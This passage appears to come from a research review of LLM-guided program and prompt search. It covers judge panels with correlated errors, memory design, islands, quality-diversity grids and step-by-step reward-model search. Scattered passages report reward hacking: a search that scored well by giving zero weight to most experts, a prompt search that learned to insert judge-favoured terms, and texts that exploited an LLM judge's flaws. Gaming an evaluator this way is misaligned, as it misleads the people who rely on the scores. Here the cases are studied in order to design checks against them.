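*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much correlated errors weaken a panel of judges. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority label from 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent judges. The first five judges alone were equivalent to 2.0.

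| Task | Independent judges the panel was worth | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Shortfall from independent voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 22.0 points |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 14.0 points |
| Choosing the better explanation | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 7.6 points |

Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers. When all nine judges agreed on an item in the main set, they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

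Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagree about, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings. The best single judge also had an advantage because it was chosen after the results were known. It was Qwen3-32B on the main set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. Someone who doesn't know which judge will do best on a new task may still prefer a panel.

Current judges of AI agents show the same pattern. In *OSReward* (2026), a test of models that judge whether an agent has completed a computer task, the top judges erred on the same difficult cases. A majority vote of three beat the best single judge by only about a percentage point, at several times the cost. Asking the same judge again changed 6 to 9 percent of its verdicts, so repeated votes can remove some random error, but not a consistent bias. *MEMENTO* (2026), a system that evolves programs for controlling agents,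 chooses its scoring program by majority vote over repeated LLM judgements.

High agreement can also mean that the judges are right. In *Re-Search* (2026), three LLM judges read a known solution and scored research ideas by how close they came to it. Their scores correlated at 0.85 to 0.88, and their verdicts matched the majority of human raters in 91.2 percent of 498 pairs. These judges agreed because they had a reliable answer to compare against. Without one, only an outside check can show whether judges agree because they are right.

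### What happens when a search uses the panel?

Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles with best-of-n selection. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and learned evaluators chose one answer per problem. The language model was weak, so even a perfect evaluator could have chosen a correct answer for only 37 percent of the problems.

| Rule | Problems with a correct answer selected |
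|---|---|
| Best single evaluator, chosen on other problems | 7.5% |
| Mean of five | 10.0% |
| Minimum of five | 10.8% |
| Mean of five minus a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |

The mean and the two cautious rules differed by only one problem, and no rule was reliably better than the mean. The five evaluators together beat the average single evaluator by 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). The evidence that the ensemble reduced inflation in the winners' scores was stronger than the evidence that it produced better winners.

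Penalising disagreement between evaluators is one way to account for uncertainty in their scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead subtracts an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty from its score, which doesn't require averaging several evaluators' scores. Both methods depend on the uncertainty estimate being high where the evaluator is wrong.

Replacing a poor judge may help more than adding others. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) searched for good prompts by repeatedly having an LLM judge compare the outputs of 20 candidates. A perfect judge would have led the search to the best prompt by the fourth round. On a task about geometric shapes, the LLM judge kept favouring prompts that ranked about sixth to eighth. With Claude 4.5 as the judge, the search found prompts for this task that beat those of a rival method at every budget tested.

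In program search, some designers add a different kind of check instead of another scorer. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a search for a way to spread work evenly across the parts of a large AI model, known as experts. The search achieved a high balance score by giving zero weight to 97 percent of the experts. The paper recommends combining measures of correctness, efficiency and robustness, and adding tests designed to expose loopholes. Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), has a second agent read the code of every candidate that passes the evaluator. A program can't become a parent if the agent decides that it exploits the scoring. The agent sees evidence that the score leaves out, but it could mistake an unfamiliar method for a trick.

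No study appears to have measured how using several evaluators changes the variety of an LLM-guided search. The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with LLM judges supplying the reward. When set to be strict, the judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia.

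With a single strict judge, the trained models refused 53 to 98 percent of the former-state capitals they had known, depending on the judge and the model. With a majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, the two models refused 85 and 95 percent. Strictness alone doesn't explain this, because random rejections that caused as many refusals overall made one model refuse only 19 percent of these capitals and the other 50 percent. The judges tended to reject the same right answers. When any one of four judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88 percent of cases.

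The training changed the generator rather than an archive, but the kinds of question played much the same role as families do in a search. The models' overall accuracy and refusal rates looked normal, and Yue and Vance saw the loss only when they counted refusals by kind of question. A search could likewise lose a family while its average score looked normal.

### Keeping one judge out of the search

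A held-out evaluator can reveal drift, though it doesn't prevent it. In the ten-family example with one evaluator guiding the search, that evaluator's approval rate rises from 12 to 28 percent over four rounds as its favourite takes over. A held-out evaluator with a different favourite would approve 12 percent of the candidates at first and 10 percent at the end, and the widening gap between the two rates would signal the drift. If the two evaluators shared a favourite, both rates would rise to 28 percent and no gap would appear.

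Researchers often use a model from another developer as the held-out judge. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026), a study of job-search queries, trained its generator with a Qwen judge and used a larger Llama model for the main evaluation. But models from different developers share many errors, so the held-out judge needs testing too. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended requests, where candidates that one judge rated highly tended to get low scores from the other, so at least one judge was a poor guide to quality on those requests.

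Which judge is held out may also matter. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) tuned prompts for legal questions against either a lenient or a strict judge. Prompts tuned to the lenient judge did better with the strict judge than prompts tuned to the strict judge did with the lenient one. They sometimes even beat prompts tuned directly to the strict judge. Tuning to the strict judge had tended to produce narrow instructions fitted to particular cases. The paper compared only two judges, so the difference may come from something else about the models rather than their strictness.

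Rotating or updating evaluators changes the target that the search optimises for, but new evaluators still need new information. *Janus* keeps a varied population of evaluator programs and refits them to the results of full tests. It also tells the language model that writes these programs where their rankings were wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that when a generator and its evaluator adapt only to each other, they may settle on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

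A designer can measure how much a panel of evaluators would help before adopting it. This requires a sample of candidates whose quality is known from exact tests or careful human review, preferably including many that the main evaluator scores highly. Subtracting the known quality from each evaluator's score gives its errors, and the average correlation between the evaluators' errors gives J_eff. The quality measure must be accurate, since any noise in it looks exactly like an error that all the evaluators share, as Afrin and Shihab show. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also recommends finding candidates that one evaluator wrongly scores highly and checking whether the others do too.

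The sample should also be broad. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an LLM judge matched human labels 80 percent of the time on the 15 cases used to adjust it, but only 51.9 percent on the full set of 54. In the same project, a prompt search guided by a judge learned to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of terms the judge favoured. A second judge that favoured the same terms would probably also have given these explanations high scores.

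## Does remembering past attempts widen or narrow the search?

A better evaluator changes the scores, but the record of past attempts in the prompt also affects what the generator proposes. That record can keep the generator within one family of solutions or lead it to others, depending on what it contains.

| What enters the next prompt | How it could widen the search | How it could narrow the search |
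|---|---|---|
| Only the best candidate | There are no older examples to copy | Every proposal starts from one family, and old failures may recur |
| The top-scoring candidates in full | They offer parts to combine, if they differ | They may be several examples of one idea |
| Short lessons | They carry knowledge between families without code to copy | A wrong or overgeneral lesson can close off a family |
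| A list of what to avoid | It steers proposals away from old ground | It can rule out a good family after one weak attempt |

Suppose the five best packing programs so far are all versions of best fit. A prompt that contains all five would probably steer the generator toward more versions of best fit. Adding the lesson "small leftover gaps waste space" could lead it to try tight fit, while adding the entry "tight fit: worse than best fit" could stop it from trying a better version.

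### Copying high scorers in cache design

*MOSAIC* (Mhapsekar, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of memory on one engineering task, cache replacement. A processor's cache is a small, fast store for data the processor may soon need again. When it is full, a replacement policy decides which block of data to remove. LRU, a simple standard policy, removes the least recently used block.

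The generator wrote policies in C++, and a processor simulator called ChampSim ran them on standard test programs. It measured the hit rate (HR), which is the share of data requests that the cache can serve, and the number of instructions completed per clock cycle (IPC), which reflects the processor's speed. The score was

score = ½ (IPC / IPC_LRU + HR / HR_LRU) − 1

so LRU itself scores 0. No learned evaluator or LLM judge took part.

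Mhapsekar and colleagues call a search's repeated copying of its own high scorers an "imitation cycle". They adapted four published search methods to the task and found that the generated code came to resemble well-known policies, with embedding similarities of 0.78 to 0.84. The adaptation of AlphaEvolve, which put its top candidates in every prompt, reached this range in about 7 rounds. The adaptation of FunSearch, which kept only the parent from earlier rounds, took about 11. Stored examples may therefore speed up imitation, but it can happen without them.

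Similarity to published policies is also different from narrowing, because a search could move far from those policies and still concentrate entirely on one family of designs.

A more controlled test changed only the memory of past attempts. The search beat SHiP++, a strong published policy, in about 60 percent of runs when the prompt contained only the best policy so far, but in none when it also contained the highest-scoring policies in full. The early high scorers resembled SHiP++, and showing them again produced more policies like them.

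### Short lessons and dissimilar parents

Mhapsekar and colleagues' system, MOSAIC, still shows the generator one parent in full but replaces the other examples with short lessons. After each successful simulation, a language model writes lessons under four headings, with at most eight entries each: principles, things to avoid, adjustable settings and open questions. MOSAIC also prompts the generator for a policy that differs in structure from those already tried.

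When progress stalls, MOSAIC prompts the generator to combine the mechanisms of two of its eight best policies. It tracks progress with a counter that starts at 5, rises by 2 after an improvement and falls by 1 after any other round. When the counter reaches zero, MOSAIC picks one policy, then a second that is as far from the first as possible in embedding distance. The idea comes from quality-diversity search, which keeps the best candidate of each kind.

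The table gives peak hit rates on the main program used in the search and average hit rates on held-out programs.

| Search | Main search program | Held-out programs |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch adaptation | 22.0% | 18.5% |
| AlphaEvolve adaptation | 40.7% | 28.2% |
| MOSAIC | 51.1% | 47.9% |
| MOSAIC without crossing | 43.3% | 26.1% |
| MOSAIC without crossing or lessons | 28.5% | 21.0% |

Removing crossing lowered the result by 7.8 percentage points on the search program and 21.8 on the held-out programs. Without crossing, lessons still added 14.8 points on the search program but only 5.1 on the held-out programs, where the result was slightly worse than the AlphaEvolve adaptation's.

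Crossing also puts complete, high-scoring programs in the prompt, so full code is not necessarily harmful. Crossing may work differently because the two programs are chosen to be unlike each other. Even so, when the system chose parents by embedding distance, 64 percent of the children had exactly the same set of mechanism types as the first parent. Choosing parents with different mechanisms cut this to 22 percent and gave a better top policy in 8 of 10 runs. The mechanism labels came partly from the generator's own descriptions, so they may overstate the variety.

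### What the lessons did on their own

*MOSAIC* tests the memory separately in an appendix. The peak hit rate was 38.0 percent with no memory, 44.8 percent with principles alone and 49.0 percent with all four headings. That 11-point gain is hard to reconcile with the main ablation, where removing any single part reduced performance by at most 7.8 points on the search program, so the two tests probably used different settings.

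Editing the lessons by hand gives the most direct evidence that the generator follows them. One run was stuck on policies that took an estimated 509 picoseconds to choose a block to remove. Mhapsekar and colleagues added two lessons on doing most of the work in advance, and the time fell to 284 picoseconds within four rounds. In another run, already at 284 picoseconds, they deleted four similar lessons and the time rose back to 509. The model, instructions and scoring stayed the same.

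Those were two selected runs, but the effects were large and in both directions. A few lines of memory can redirect a search, so a wrong lesson could hurt as much as a good one helps. Deleting lessons can also reopen an area of the search. When the team removed every lesson that mentioned one common mechanism from a run that had stopped improving, the best 5 percent of later policies improved by 0.4 percent, while the average barely changed.

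### How far to trust the comparison

The rival methods were Mhapsekar and colleagues' own adaptations, and some differed greatly from the originals. The original FunSearch, for example, keeps an archive and shows the generator two parents. The rivals in the hit-rate comparison mainly used one small model, gpt-oss-20b, while MOSAIC rotated among four models. In a separate test, rotation scored 0.55 for novelty and single models scored between 0.37 and 0.41, so some of MOSAIC's variety came from using several models.

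The budgets may not have matched either. The comparison nominally gave each method 50 rounds, but MOSAIC's 51.1 percent came from a run of 275. The held-out results also conflict. The paper reports an average of 47.9 percent on four held-out programs, but elsewhere gives 40.8 to 42.8 percent for all nine programs other than the main one, including those four.

Hit rate is also a poor proxy for speed. Among 90 of MOSAIC's policies, the fastest had mid-range hit rates. In a wider comparison using instructions per cycle (IPC), MOSAIC's policy lost 0.31 percent on held-out programs, while nine other LLM-guided searches lost 1.0 to 2.4 percent. The largest loss came from a search that retrieved its top-scoring programs as examples. But MOSAIC's held-out IPC was only about 1.2 percent above that of the best rival, a much smaller lead than one would expect from the hit rates.

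### Pruning the history and going back

A memory of summaries can also narrow a search if it grows without limit. Most attempts fail, so a full record consists mostly of failures. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PACEvolve*, call this "context pollution". They suggest that a long history leads the generator to propose more ideas like those already in it, even when those ideas have done badly. In their searches for an equation, runs that made little progress early rarely recovered.

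The PACEvolve system groups experiments under broader ideas. It keeps at most five ideas in the prompt, with up to 20 experiments under each. When an idea has more than 20, a language model condenses them into a short summary. When there are more than five ideas, the model drops the least promising. A separate permanent log records what the search has tried so that it doesn't repeat failures.

Pruning cannot remove a mediocre idea that still has the best score. PACEvolve therefore also goes back to an earlier state when progress slows. If e_t is the lowest error found by round t and e* is the target, here zero, the progress in one round is

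R_t = (e_{t−1} − e_t) / (e_{t−1} − e*)

and the running average is

m_t = 0.85 · m_{t−1} + 0.15 · R_t

When the average m_t falls below 0.001, the system returns to an earlier point in the run, usually an early one, and removes the later history from the prompt. If the search halves its error after progress has nearly stopped, this adds 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 to the average, and the system can then run for about 27 more rounds without improvement before it goes back. After a 1 percent improvement, it can run for only a few.

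When two populations of candidates run in parallel, one that stalls can either go back or borrow from the other. Yan and colleagues compared both versions with existing systems on an equation for the motion of an oscillator, running each system ten times for 1,000 rounds. The evaluator computed the error exactly. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the error, so −6 means one millionth and lower is better.

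| System | Best run | Mean | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | −6.35 | −5.35 | −3.42 |
| OpenEvolve | −7.11 | −5.40 | −4.02 |
| CodeEvolve | −7.26 | −4.97 | −3.99 |
| PACEvolve, one population | −8.23 | −5.87 | −4.71 |
| PACEvolve, two populations | −8.24 | −6.11 | −4.73 |

Yan and colleagues' ablation started with a version that added a summary of every attempt to the prompt, then introduced PACEvolve's parts one at a time. Organising and pruning the history clearly improved the average and the best runs, but the worst runs remained stuck. Adding backtracking eliminated those poor runs and made the best ones slightly worse. They show these two effects in a plot of the ten runs. For the last step, exchange between populations, their table shows that the mean changed from −5.87 to −6.11, an error about 1.7 times smaller. The best and worst runs hardly changed.

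This is good evidence that an ever-growing history can hurt, but it doesn't show which part of the remedy matters most. The first step added the grouping, the limits and the failure log together, and going back changes the starting candidate as well as the history. The ablation also tested only one equation and measured error rather than the number of families.

### Rejected candidates that come back

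PACEvolve's log depends on a language model to recognise what the search has already tried. *Visible but Not Avoided* (Chen, Chen and Vong, 2026) tested whether models avoid rejected candidates when the rejections are in the prompt. Three open models tried to improve an agent that operates phone screens, choosing one of 40 listed edits to its instructions and settings each round. The search kept an edit only if it raised the agent's accuracy by more than two percentage points on 60 test items.

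Every edit had a fixed name, so the researchers could identify repeats exactly. The evaluation was also fixed, so retrying a rejected edit with the same existing edits wasted the round.

Chen and colleagues first gave the models histories in which most of the rejected edits were chosen at random. The models almost never chose a rejected edit. They did so much more often in 36 searches of 30 rounds, where the rejected edits were their own earlier choices. The last column compares the repeat rate with the rate when the history was hidden, at points sampled from the searches.

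| Model | Repeats with the prepared history | Repeats in its own searches | Effect of showing the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B | 0 of 60 | 20% | −57 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 5 of 60 | 66% | +31 points |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0 of 60 | 19% | −36 points |

Even without the history, the models tended to choose the edits that had been rejected. The history reduced this tendency for Gemma and Qwen, but only to about the repeat rate of choosing at random from the menu. It made repeats more likely for Mistral. Including repeats whose rejection was no longer visible, the three models spent 28 to 63 percent of their valid rounds on combinations that the search had already evaluated.

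Clearer wording reduced repeats. At 120 points taken from the searches, the average repeat rate was 30 percent with the ordinary history. Adding a sentence stating that certain edits were already in use or had been tried and rejected cut it to 9 percent. Adding "Do not propose any of them" brought it to 3 percent, although this drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Listing the same edits by name without their status had little effect.

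The details of past failures were less useful. Deleting these examples lowered the repeat rate by 17 percentage points. Replacing them with irrelevant text of about the same length lowered it by only 7, so part of the problem was the amount of text. The pattern varied by model, and for Mistral the amount of text accounted for nearly all of the effect.

In a further test, a related model that reasons before answering repeated a rejected edit at 2 of 40 points, compared with 18 of 40 for a version that doesn't. Stronger reasoning models may therefore repeat rejected edits less often, though the two versions also differed in training. Chen and colleagues tested the wording at single points, so they don't show whether fewer repeats lead to a better final agent.

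When candidates have exact names, an ordinary program can block repeats without relying on the generator. Repeats are harder to block in free-form code, because the same idea can be written in many ways. A list of rejected programs also doesn't stop a search from proposing many new variants of the best-fit heuristic.

### Limiting a whole family

Chemists dealt with a similar problem before LLM-guided search became common. Blaschke, Engkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Memory-assisted reinforcement learning for diverse molecular de novo design*, trained a small neural network to generate molecules that a learned classifier predicted would act on a chosen receptor in the brain. Without a memory, the network kept returning to the same area of chemistry. They added a filter that counts high-scoring molecules by family, such as those with the same core structure, or *scaffold*. In a later formulation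 by Gummesson Svensson, Tyrchan and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning for de novo Drug Design*, the rule for scaffolds is

reward = 0 if S ≥ h and N ≥ m; otherwise reward = S

Here S is the molecule's score, h is the threshold for a high score, N is the number of high-scoring molecules already stored with the same scaffold, and m is the limit, 25 by default. With the default limit, the 26th high-scoring molecule on a scaffold receives no reward, however high its score.

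Blaschke and colleagues tested four definitions of a family on two receptors, DRD2 and HTR1A, generating 30,000 molecules in each run. The last column gives the range across the four definitions.

| Distinct molecules or scaffolds | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| DRD2: molecules predicted to be active | 5,143 | 21,486–22,784 |
| DRD2: scaffolds among them | 2,635 | 14,850–20,712 |
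| HTR1A: molecules predicted to be active | 9,323 | 16,779–17,597 |
| HTR1A: scaffolds among them | 7,312 | 13,304–15,531 |

Part of the increase probably came from fewer duplicates, since the table counts each molecule once. The predictions might also be wrong, because the same classifier that guided the search was used to count the successes. As a partial check, Blaschke and colleagues counted the generated molecules that were similar to known active molecules the classifier had not seen in training. For DRD2, this count rose from 759 to between 3,401 and 6,130. The filter therefore led the search to more chemistry known to be relevant, though nobody made or tested the new molecules.

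They also tried *experience replay*, which repeatedly trains the generator on its earlier high scorers. Replay alone produced less variety than the filter alone, but the two together produced the most. Replay may work better with the filter because replay provides several good starting points and the filter stops the search from staying at any of them. *Augmented Memory* also deletes a scaffold's molecules from the replay store once that scaffold reaches its limit.

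Later work has kept the filter and added to it. Gummesson Svensson and colleagues found that combining a penalty for repeated structures with a bonus for unfamiliar molecules generally increased variety. *Diverse Mini-Batch Selection in Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Chemical Exploration* (2025) found that training on a varied selection from each batch can produce more scaffolds even with a filter in place.

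The limit has to suit the size of the families. In the earlier ten-family example, suppose 1,000 candidates per round start evenly divided among the families, and the search stops sampling any family with 25 survivors. The favourite reaches the limit in the first round. The other nine have 10 survivors each after one round, about 21 after two and more than 25 after three, so the search would then have no families left to sample. A limit of 25 works for scaffolds because there are thousands of them, but packing programs would need a much higher limit or a temporary one.

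These filters also changed the rewards used to train the generator. A prompted LLM with fixed weights doesn't learn from a reward of zero, so a program search would have to stop drawing parents and examples from the closed family.

### What to put in the prompt

The evidence supports using one good parent, a few short lessons and, when progress stops, a second strong candidate built on a different idea. The evidence is weakest for lessons, which did little for held-out results in *MOSAIC* when used without crossing. The search for faster logic and scheduling models described earlier also gives some support for using dissimilar examples, though mainly on one kind of problem.

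Each lesson should include the evidence for it and expire unless new results support it. "Tight fit failed once with a gap of 5" leaves room for another attempt that "avoid tight fit" would rule out. The same applies to lessons from successes, because removing only the lessons from failures leaves the leading idea in every prompt.

A program should check for exact repeats. Where that isn't possible, the prompt should state plainly that the listed candidates have already been tried and rejected. A limit on each family addresses narrowing more directly than a list of individual failures, but the evidence for it comes from molecule generators trained by reinforcement learning. The LLM studies here measured performance, code similarity or exact repeats, and none compared all four kinds of memory by the number of families explored with each.

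## Does reserving places for different candidates help?

A family limit stops a search from returning to ideas that have already succeeded many times. Other rules reserve places for candidates that differ from the leaders, even when they score lower. These rules can keep a weak but promising family in the search if they sort candidates by idea, but many program searches sort them by other traits, such as length. Variety can also protect a search from its evaluator's mistakes, because similar candidates tend to share scoring errors.

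### Separate populations

*Islands* are populations of candidates that each draw parents only from their own members. Many systems copy candidates between islands from time to time, which *EvoMaestro* (2026) and most other papers call *migration*. In CodeEvolve, an open-source system by Assumpção and colleagues, the islands usually form a ring, and each island copies some of its top candidates to its neighbours at fixed intervals. An island's best candidate is not copied, and no candidate migrates more than once, which keeps one leader from spreading to every island. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) instead shows an island's language-model agent a list of strong programs from the two neighbouring islands, and the agent decides whether to use any of them.

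Islands protect a search from losing families by chance. If genetic drift leaves each of five separate islands with only one of ten equally good families, the search ends with 10 × (1 − 0.9^5) ≈ 4.1 different families on average.

Islands do not protect against a bias that they all share. The evaluator's favourite family takes over each island just as it would a single population. A generator with one preferred design will also produce it on all five islands, unless the islands use different models or prompts.

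Migration allows new combinations but removes some of the protection. When a high-scoring best-fit program moves to an island of tight-fit programs, the generator can combine the two ideas. But the best-fit program is also favoured as a parent, and its descendants may displace the tight-fit programs.

### A grid that keeps the best of each kind

*MAP-Elites* is the best-known form of quality-diversity search. The designer chooses a few traits and divides them into a grid, in which each cell holds one candidate. A round has four steps:

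1. Pick a random candidate from the grid as the parent.
2. Have the generator alter it.
3. Measure the new candidate's quality and traits.
4. Put it in the cell that matches its traits if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate.

A new candidate therefore competes only with the candidate already in its cell. Suppose a search has produced six packing programs and has room for four.

| Program | Family | Length | Speed | Score |
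|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best fit | Short | Fast | 91 |
| B | Best fit | Short | Slow | 90 |
| C | Best fit | Long | Fast | 92 |
| D | Best fit | Long | Slow | 93 |
| E | Tight fit | Short | Fast | 84 |
| F | Tight fit | Long | Slow | 86 |

An archive that keeps the four highest-scoring programs holds A, B, C and D, so it contains no tight-fit programs. A grid that sorts programs by family and length holds A, D, E and F. Tight fit keeps two of the four places in the grid, although both of its programs score below every best-fit program. This gives tight fit a chance to get the few more attempts it may need to overtake best fit.

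A grid of length by speed again holds A, B, C and D, because E loses its cell to A and F loses its cell to D. The grid is full, so its coverage is perfect, but it contains only one idea. A grid preserves differences only in the traits that define it.

Real program searches often use grids of this less helpful kind. *RankEvolve* (Nian, Park and colleagues, 2026) searched for better formulas for ranking search results, using a grid that sorted programs by code length and by how much their text differed from the rest of the population. Assumpção and colleagues recommend score and running time as default traits. All four traits are easy to compute, but two versions of best fit can differ in every one of them.

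The size of the grid matters too. Nian and colleagues used 12 × 12 cells on each of three islands, or 432 cells, for a run of 300 steps. The run's own proposals can't fill the grid, so there may be many programs that enter an empty cell without having to beat an existing program. A coarser grid would force more comparisons but leave room for fewer kinds of program.

A reserved place also does little good if the search rarely uses the candidate in it. With A, D, E and F in the archive, a uniform choice of parents would take half of them from tight fit. CodeEvolve can choose parents in proportion to 1/rank, and tight fit, in third and fourth place, would then supply (1/3 + 1/4) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 28 percent. In OpenEvolve, according to *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026), the grid supplies extra example programs for the prompt but does not affect which parent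 is chosen. A low-scoring family could then keep appearing in prompts as an example without ever being chosen as a parent.

### Rejecting near-copies

A simpler rule compares each new candidate with the stored ones and rejects it if the similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95. Some versions ask an LLM to judge whether a very similar program is meaningfully new. The rule avoids evaluating trivial edits, but *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) found no consistent gain from it across five tasks.

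The rule sets no limit on a family as a whole, so a text filter would accept all four of the earlier one-line versions of best fit. A stricter threshold could instead reject a new idea that differs from an old one by a single sign.

### Do program searches need these rules?

The clearest evidence for islands comes from *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026), whose method searches for useful ways to transform the columns of a data table. Its islands hold different families of transformations, so they directly reserve places for different kinds of ideas. Merging the islands into a single pool reduced performance more than any other change tested, and the search concentrated on a few dominant patterns.

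Some mixing between islands can work better than complete isolation. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) varied the probability that the generator combined programs from different islands. On the one task tested, results improved steadily as this probability rose from 0 to 0.5, the highest value tried. Removing the clusters that grouped programs within each island made results much worse, even with this mixing.

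The right number of islands seems to depend on the task. *AdaEvolve* (2026) normally creates islands as needed during the search, but its ablation also fixed the number at two or five. In circle packing, where the score is the total radius of the circles that fit in a square, two islands averaged 2.619 and five averaged 2.589. On a signal-processing task, five islands scored higher than two (0.609 against 0.551), though the five-island results varied widely. On both tasks, performance fell most when the system no longer gave the generator written advice after progress stalled, a feature unrelated to islands.

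Assumpção and colleagues report that both the grid and the pattern of migration were important for beating AlphaEvolve's published result on a circle-packing problem. In their main ablation, the full CodeEvolve system also beat a plain evolutionary search, but the two differed in several parts at once. OpenEvolve also has islands and a grid, yet CodeEvolve had better average results on seven of nine problems, so these features evidently do not decide the outcome on their own.

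Reserving places for different candidates isn't always necessary. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single script that improves one leading program at a time, with no islands and no database of programs. The script broke ten records on Packomania, a public list of the best known packings, for $28.

*VendiEvolve*, also from 2026, does not require choosing traits. It measures the variety of the whole population without labels, and keeps using programs that differ in meaning as examples in later prompts. The paper reports better final results on circle packing and says the method preserved useful intermediate designs in a search for 3D objects. The approach is promising where nobody can list the families beforehand, but it depends on the similarity measure registering new ideas as different.

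Circle packing has an exact evaluator, and the other comparisons also scored programs by computed performance. These comparisons therefore show how reserving places affects the generator's tendencies and the reuse of successful programs, but not what happens when the scores are wrong.

### When one model judges both quality and kind

Program length is easy to measure, but no formula can determine whether a story is romance or horror. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a language model to judge both how good a text is and which kind it is. The method, QDAIF, uses the probabilities of the model's possible answers to compute a score and choose a cell. The grids sorted opinions about eating vegetables from negative to positive, and short stories about a spy and a politician by genre, by ending or by both.

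The main measure was the *QD score*, the sum of the best quality scores in all the cells. QDAIF clearly beat every alternative, but the quality scores came from the same model that guided the search. The results were different when people rated samples of the texts without knowing which method had produced them. The human version of the QD score adds up their quality ratings for each kind of text they could identify. The table shows averages over three tasks.

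| Method | Human QD score | Human quality rating | Agreement between people and model on kind | Agreement between two people on kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, no search | 0.767 | 4.13 | 80% | 87% |
| Search for quality only | 0.650 | 3.53 | 63% | 73% |
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 | 83% | 80% |

QDAIF did much better than the search for quality alone, which supports reserving places for different kinds of candidate. But it barely beat a fixed prompt with three varied examples, and human raters found the fixed prompt's texts slightly better. Much of QDAIF's lead therefore depended on its own judge. The raters were co-authors and colleagues who read only a small selection of texts, so modest differences in their ratings are weak evidence.

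When QDAIF's texts were sorted by kind, agreement between the model and people was as high as agreement among people. The model was weaker at judging quality. Its scores generally followed human ratings, but less closely between 0.995 and 1, the range in which the search selects its winners. Bradley and colleagues suspect that some texts scored well by exploiting flaws in the model's judging.

A grid can limit the effect of a scoring loophole that benefits only one family of candidates, because the overrated candidates fill only their own cells. But if the loophole works for every family, as when the judge adds points for a certain phrase, the phrase can spread to the winner of every cell. The archive will then hold many kinds of story that all contain that phrase.

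Errors about a program's kind cause a different problem, because the grid tends to preserve them when they favour a stronger family. In the packing grid, suppose the judge mistakes 2 percent of best-fit programs for tight fit, and the real tight-fit program in a cell scores 86. A best-fit program that scores 93 takes over the cell if it is mislabelled. After 100 such proposals, the chance that this has happened at least once is 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 percent. A real tight-fit program must then score above 93 to regain the cell.

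Running the same search with one judge for quality and another for kind would easily separate these two types of error, but no later study seems to have done this. Bradley and colleagues suggested using several models with different weaknesses, but language models share so many errors that this may help less than they hoped.

"Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback" (QDAIF) also found that variety in the chosen traits can hide sameness elsewhere. When the grid sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on that character and neglected how the two interacted. In a poetry test, GPT-4 wrote the poems and judged their quality and kind. QDAIF scored 130, against 76 for unguided poems, but some kinds, including certain limericks, never appeared. Telling the generator which kind to write next fixed this. The improved version scored about the same as requesting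 high-quality poems of randomly chosen kinds. If a designer can name the kinds in advance, asking for them directly may work as well as an archive.

### Why errors build up in step-by-step search

Joo and Klabjan (2026) make the clearest argument that variety protects against evaluator error, in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. As in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the searches they study build a mathematical solution step by step, using a process reward model to choose which partial solutions to continue.

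Suppose the search keeps only the highest-scoring partial solution, and only one candidate can still reach the right answer. Its true value is 2 points higher than that of the dead ends, and the evaluator's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The good candidate loses about 18 percent of the time against three dead ends and about 40 percent against 15, because the evaluator has more chances to overrate a dead end by a large amount. Generating more continuations makes it more likely that a good one exists, but may also make it harder to pick out.

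The search takes this risk at every step and can't recover a partial solution after dropping it. If the chance of losing all the good ones is δ at each step, the chance of having lost them within T steps is

1 − (1 − δ)^T

With δ = 2 percent and 30 steps, this comes to 45 percent. Joo and Klabjan prove a lower bound on the failure rate that compounds over steps in the same way. Their proof assumes the evaluator's errors stay the same size or shrink as the solution gets longer. So the total risk grows with depth even when the evaluator is no worse at later steps.

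Keeping several partial solutions reduces the risk. If the search keeps four, it fails only when at least four dead ends outscore every good candidate. That is unlikely when the evaluator's errors are independent. But if the four dead ends are nearly the same solution in different words, a single error can raise all four scores.

### Choosing a set whose errors don't coincide

Joo and Klabjan's method, *maximin search*, scores the selected set as a whole. It chooses the set that maximises

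sᵀq − B√(qᵀKq)

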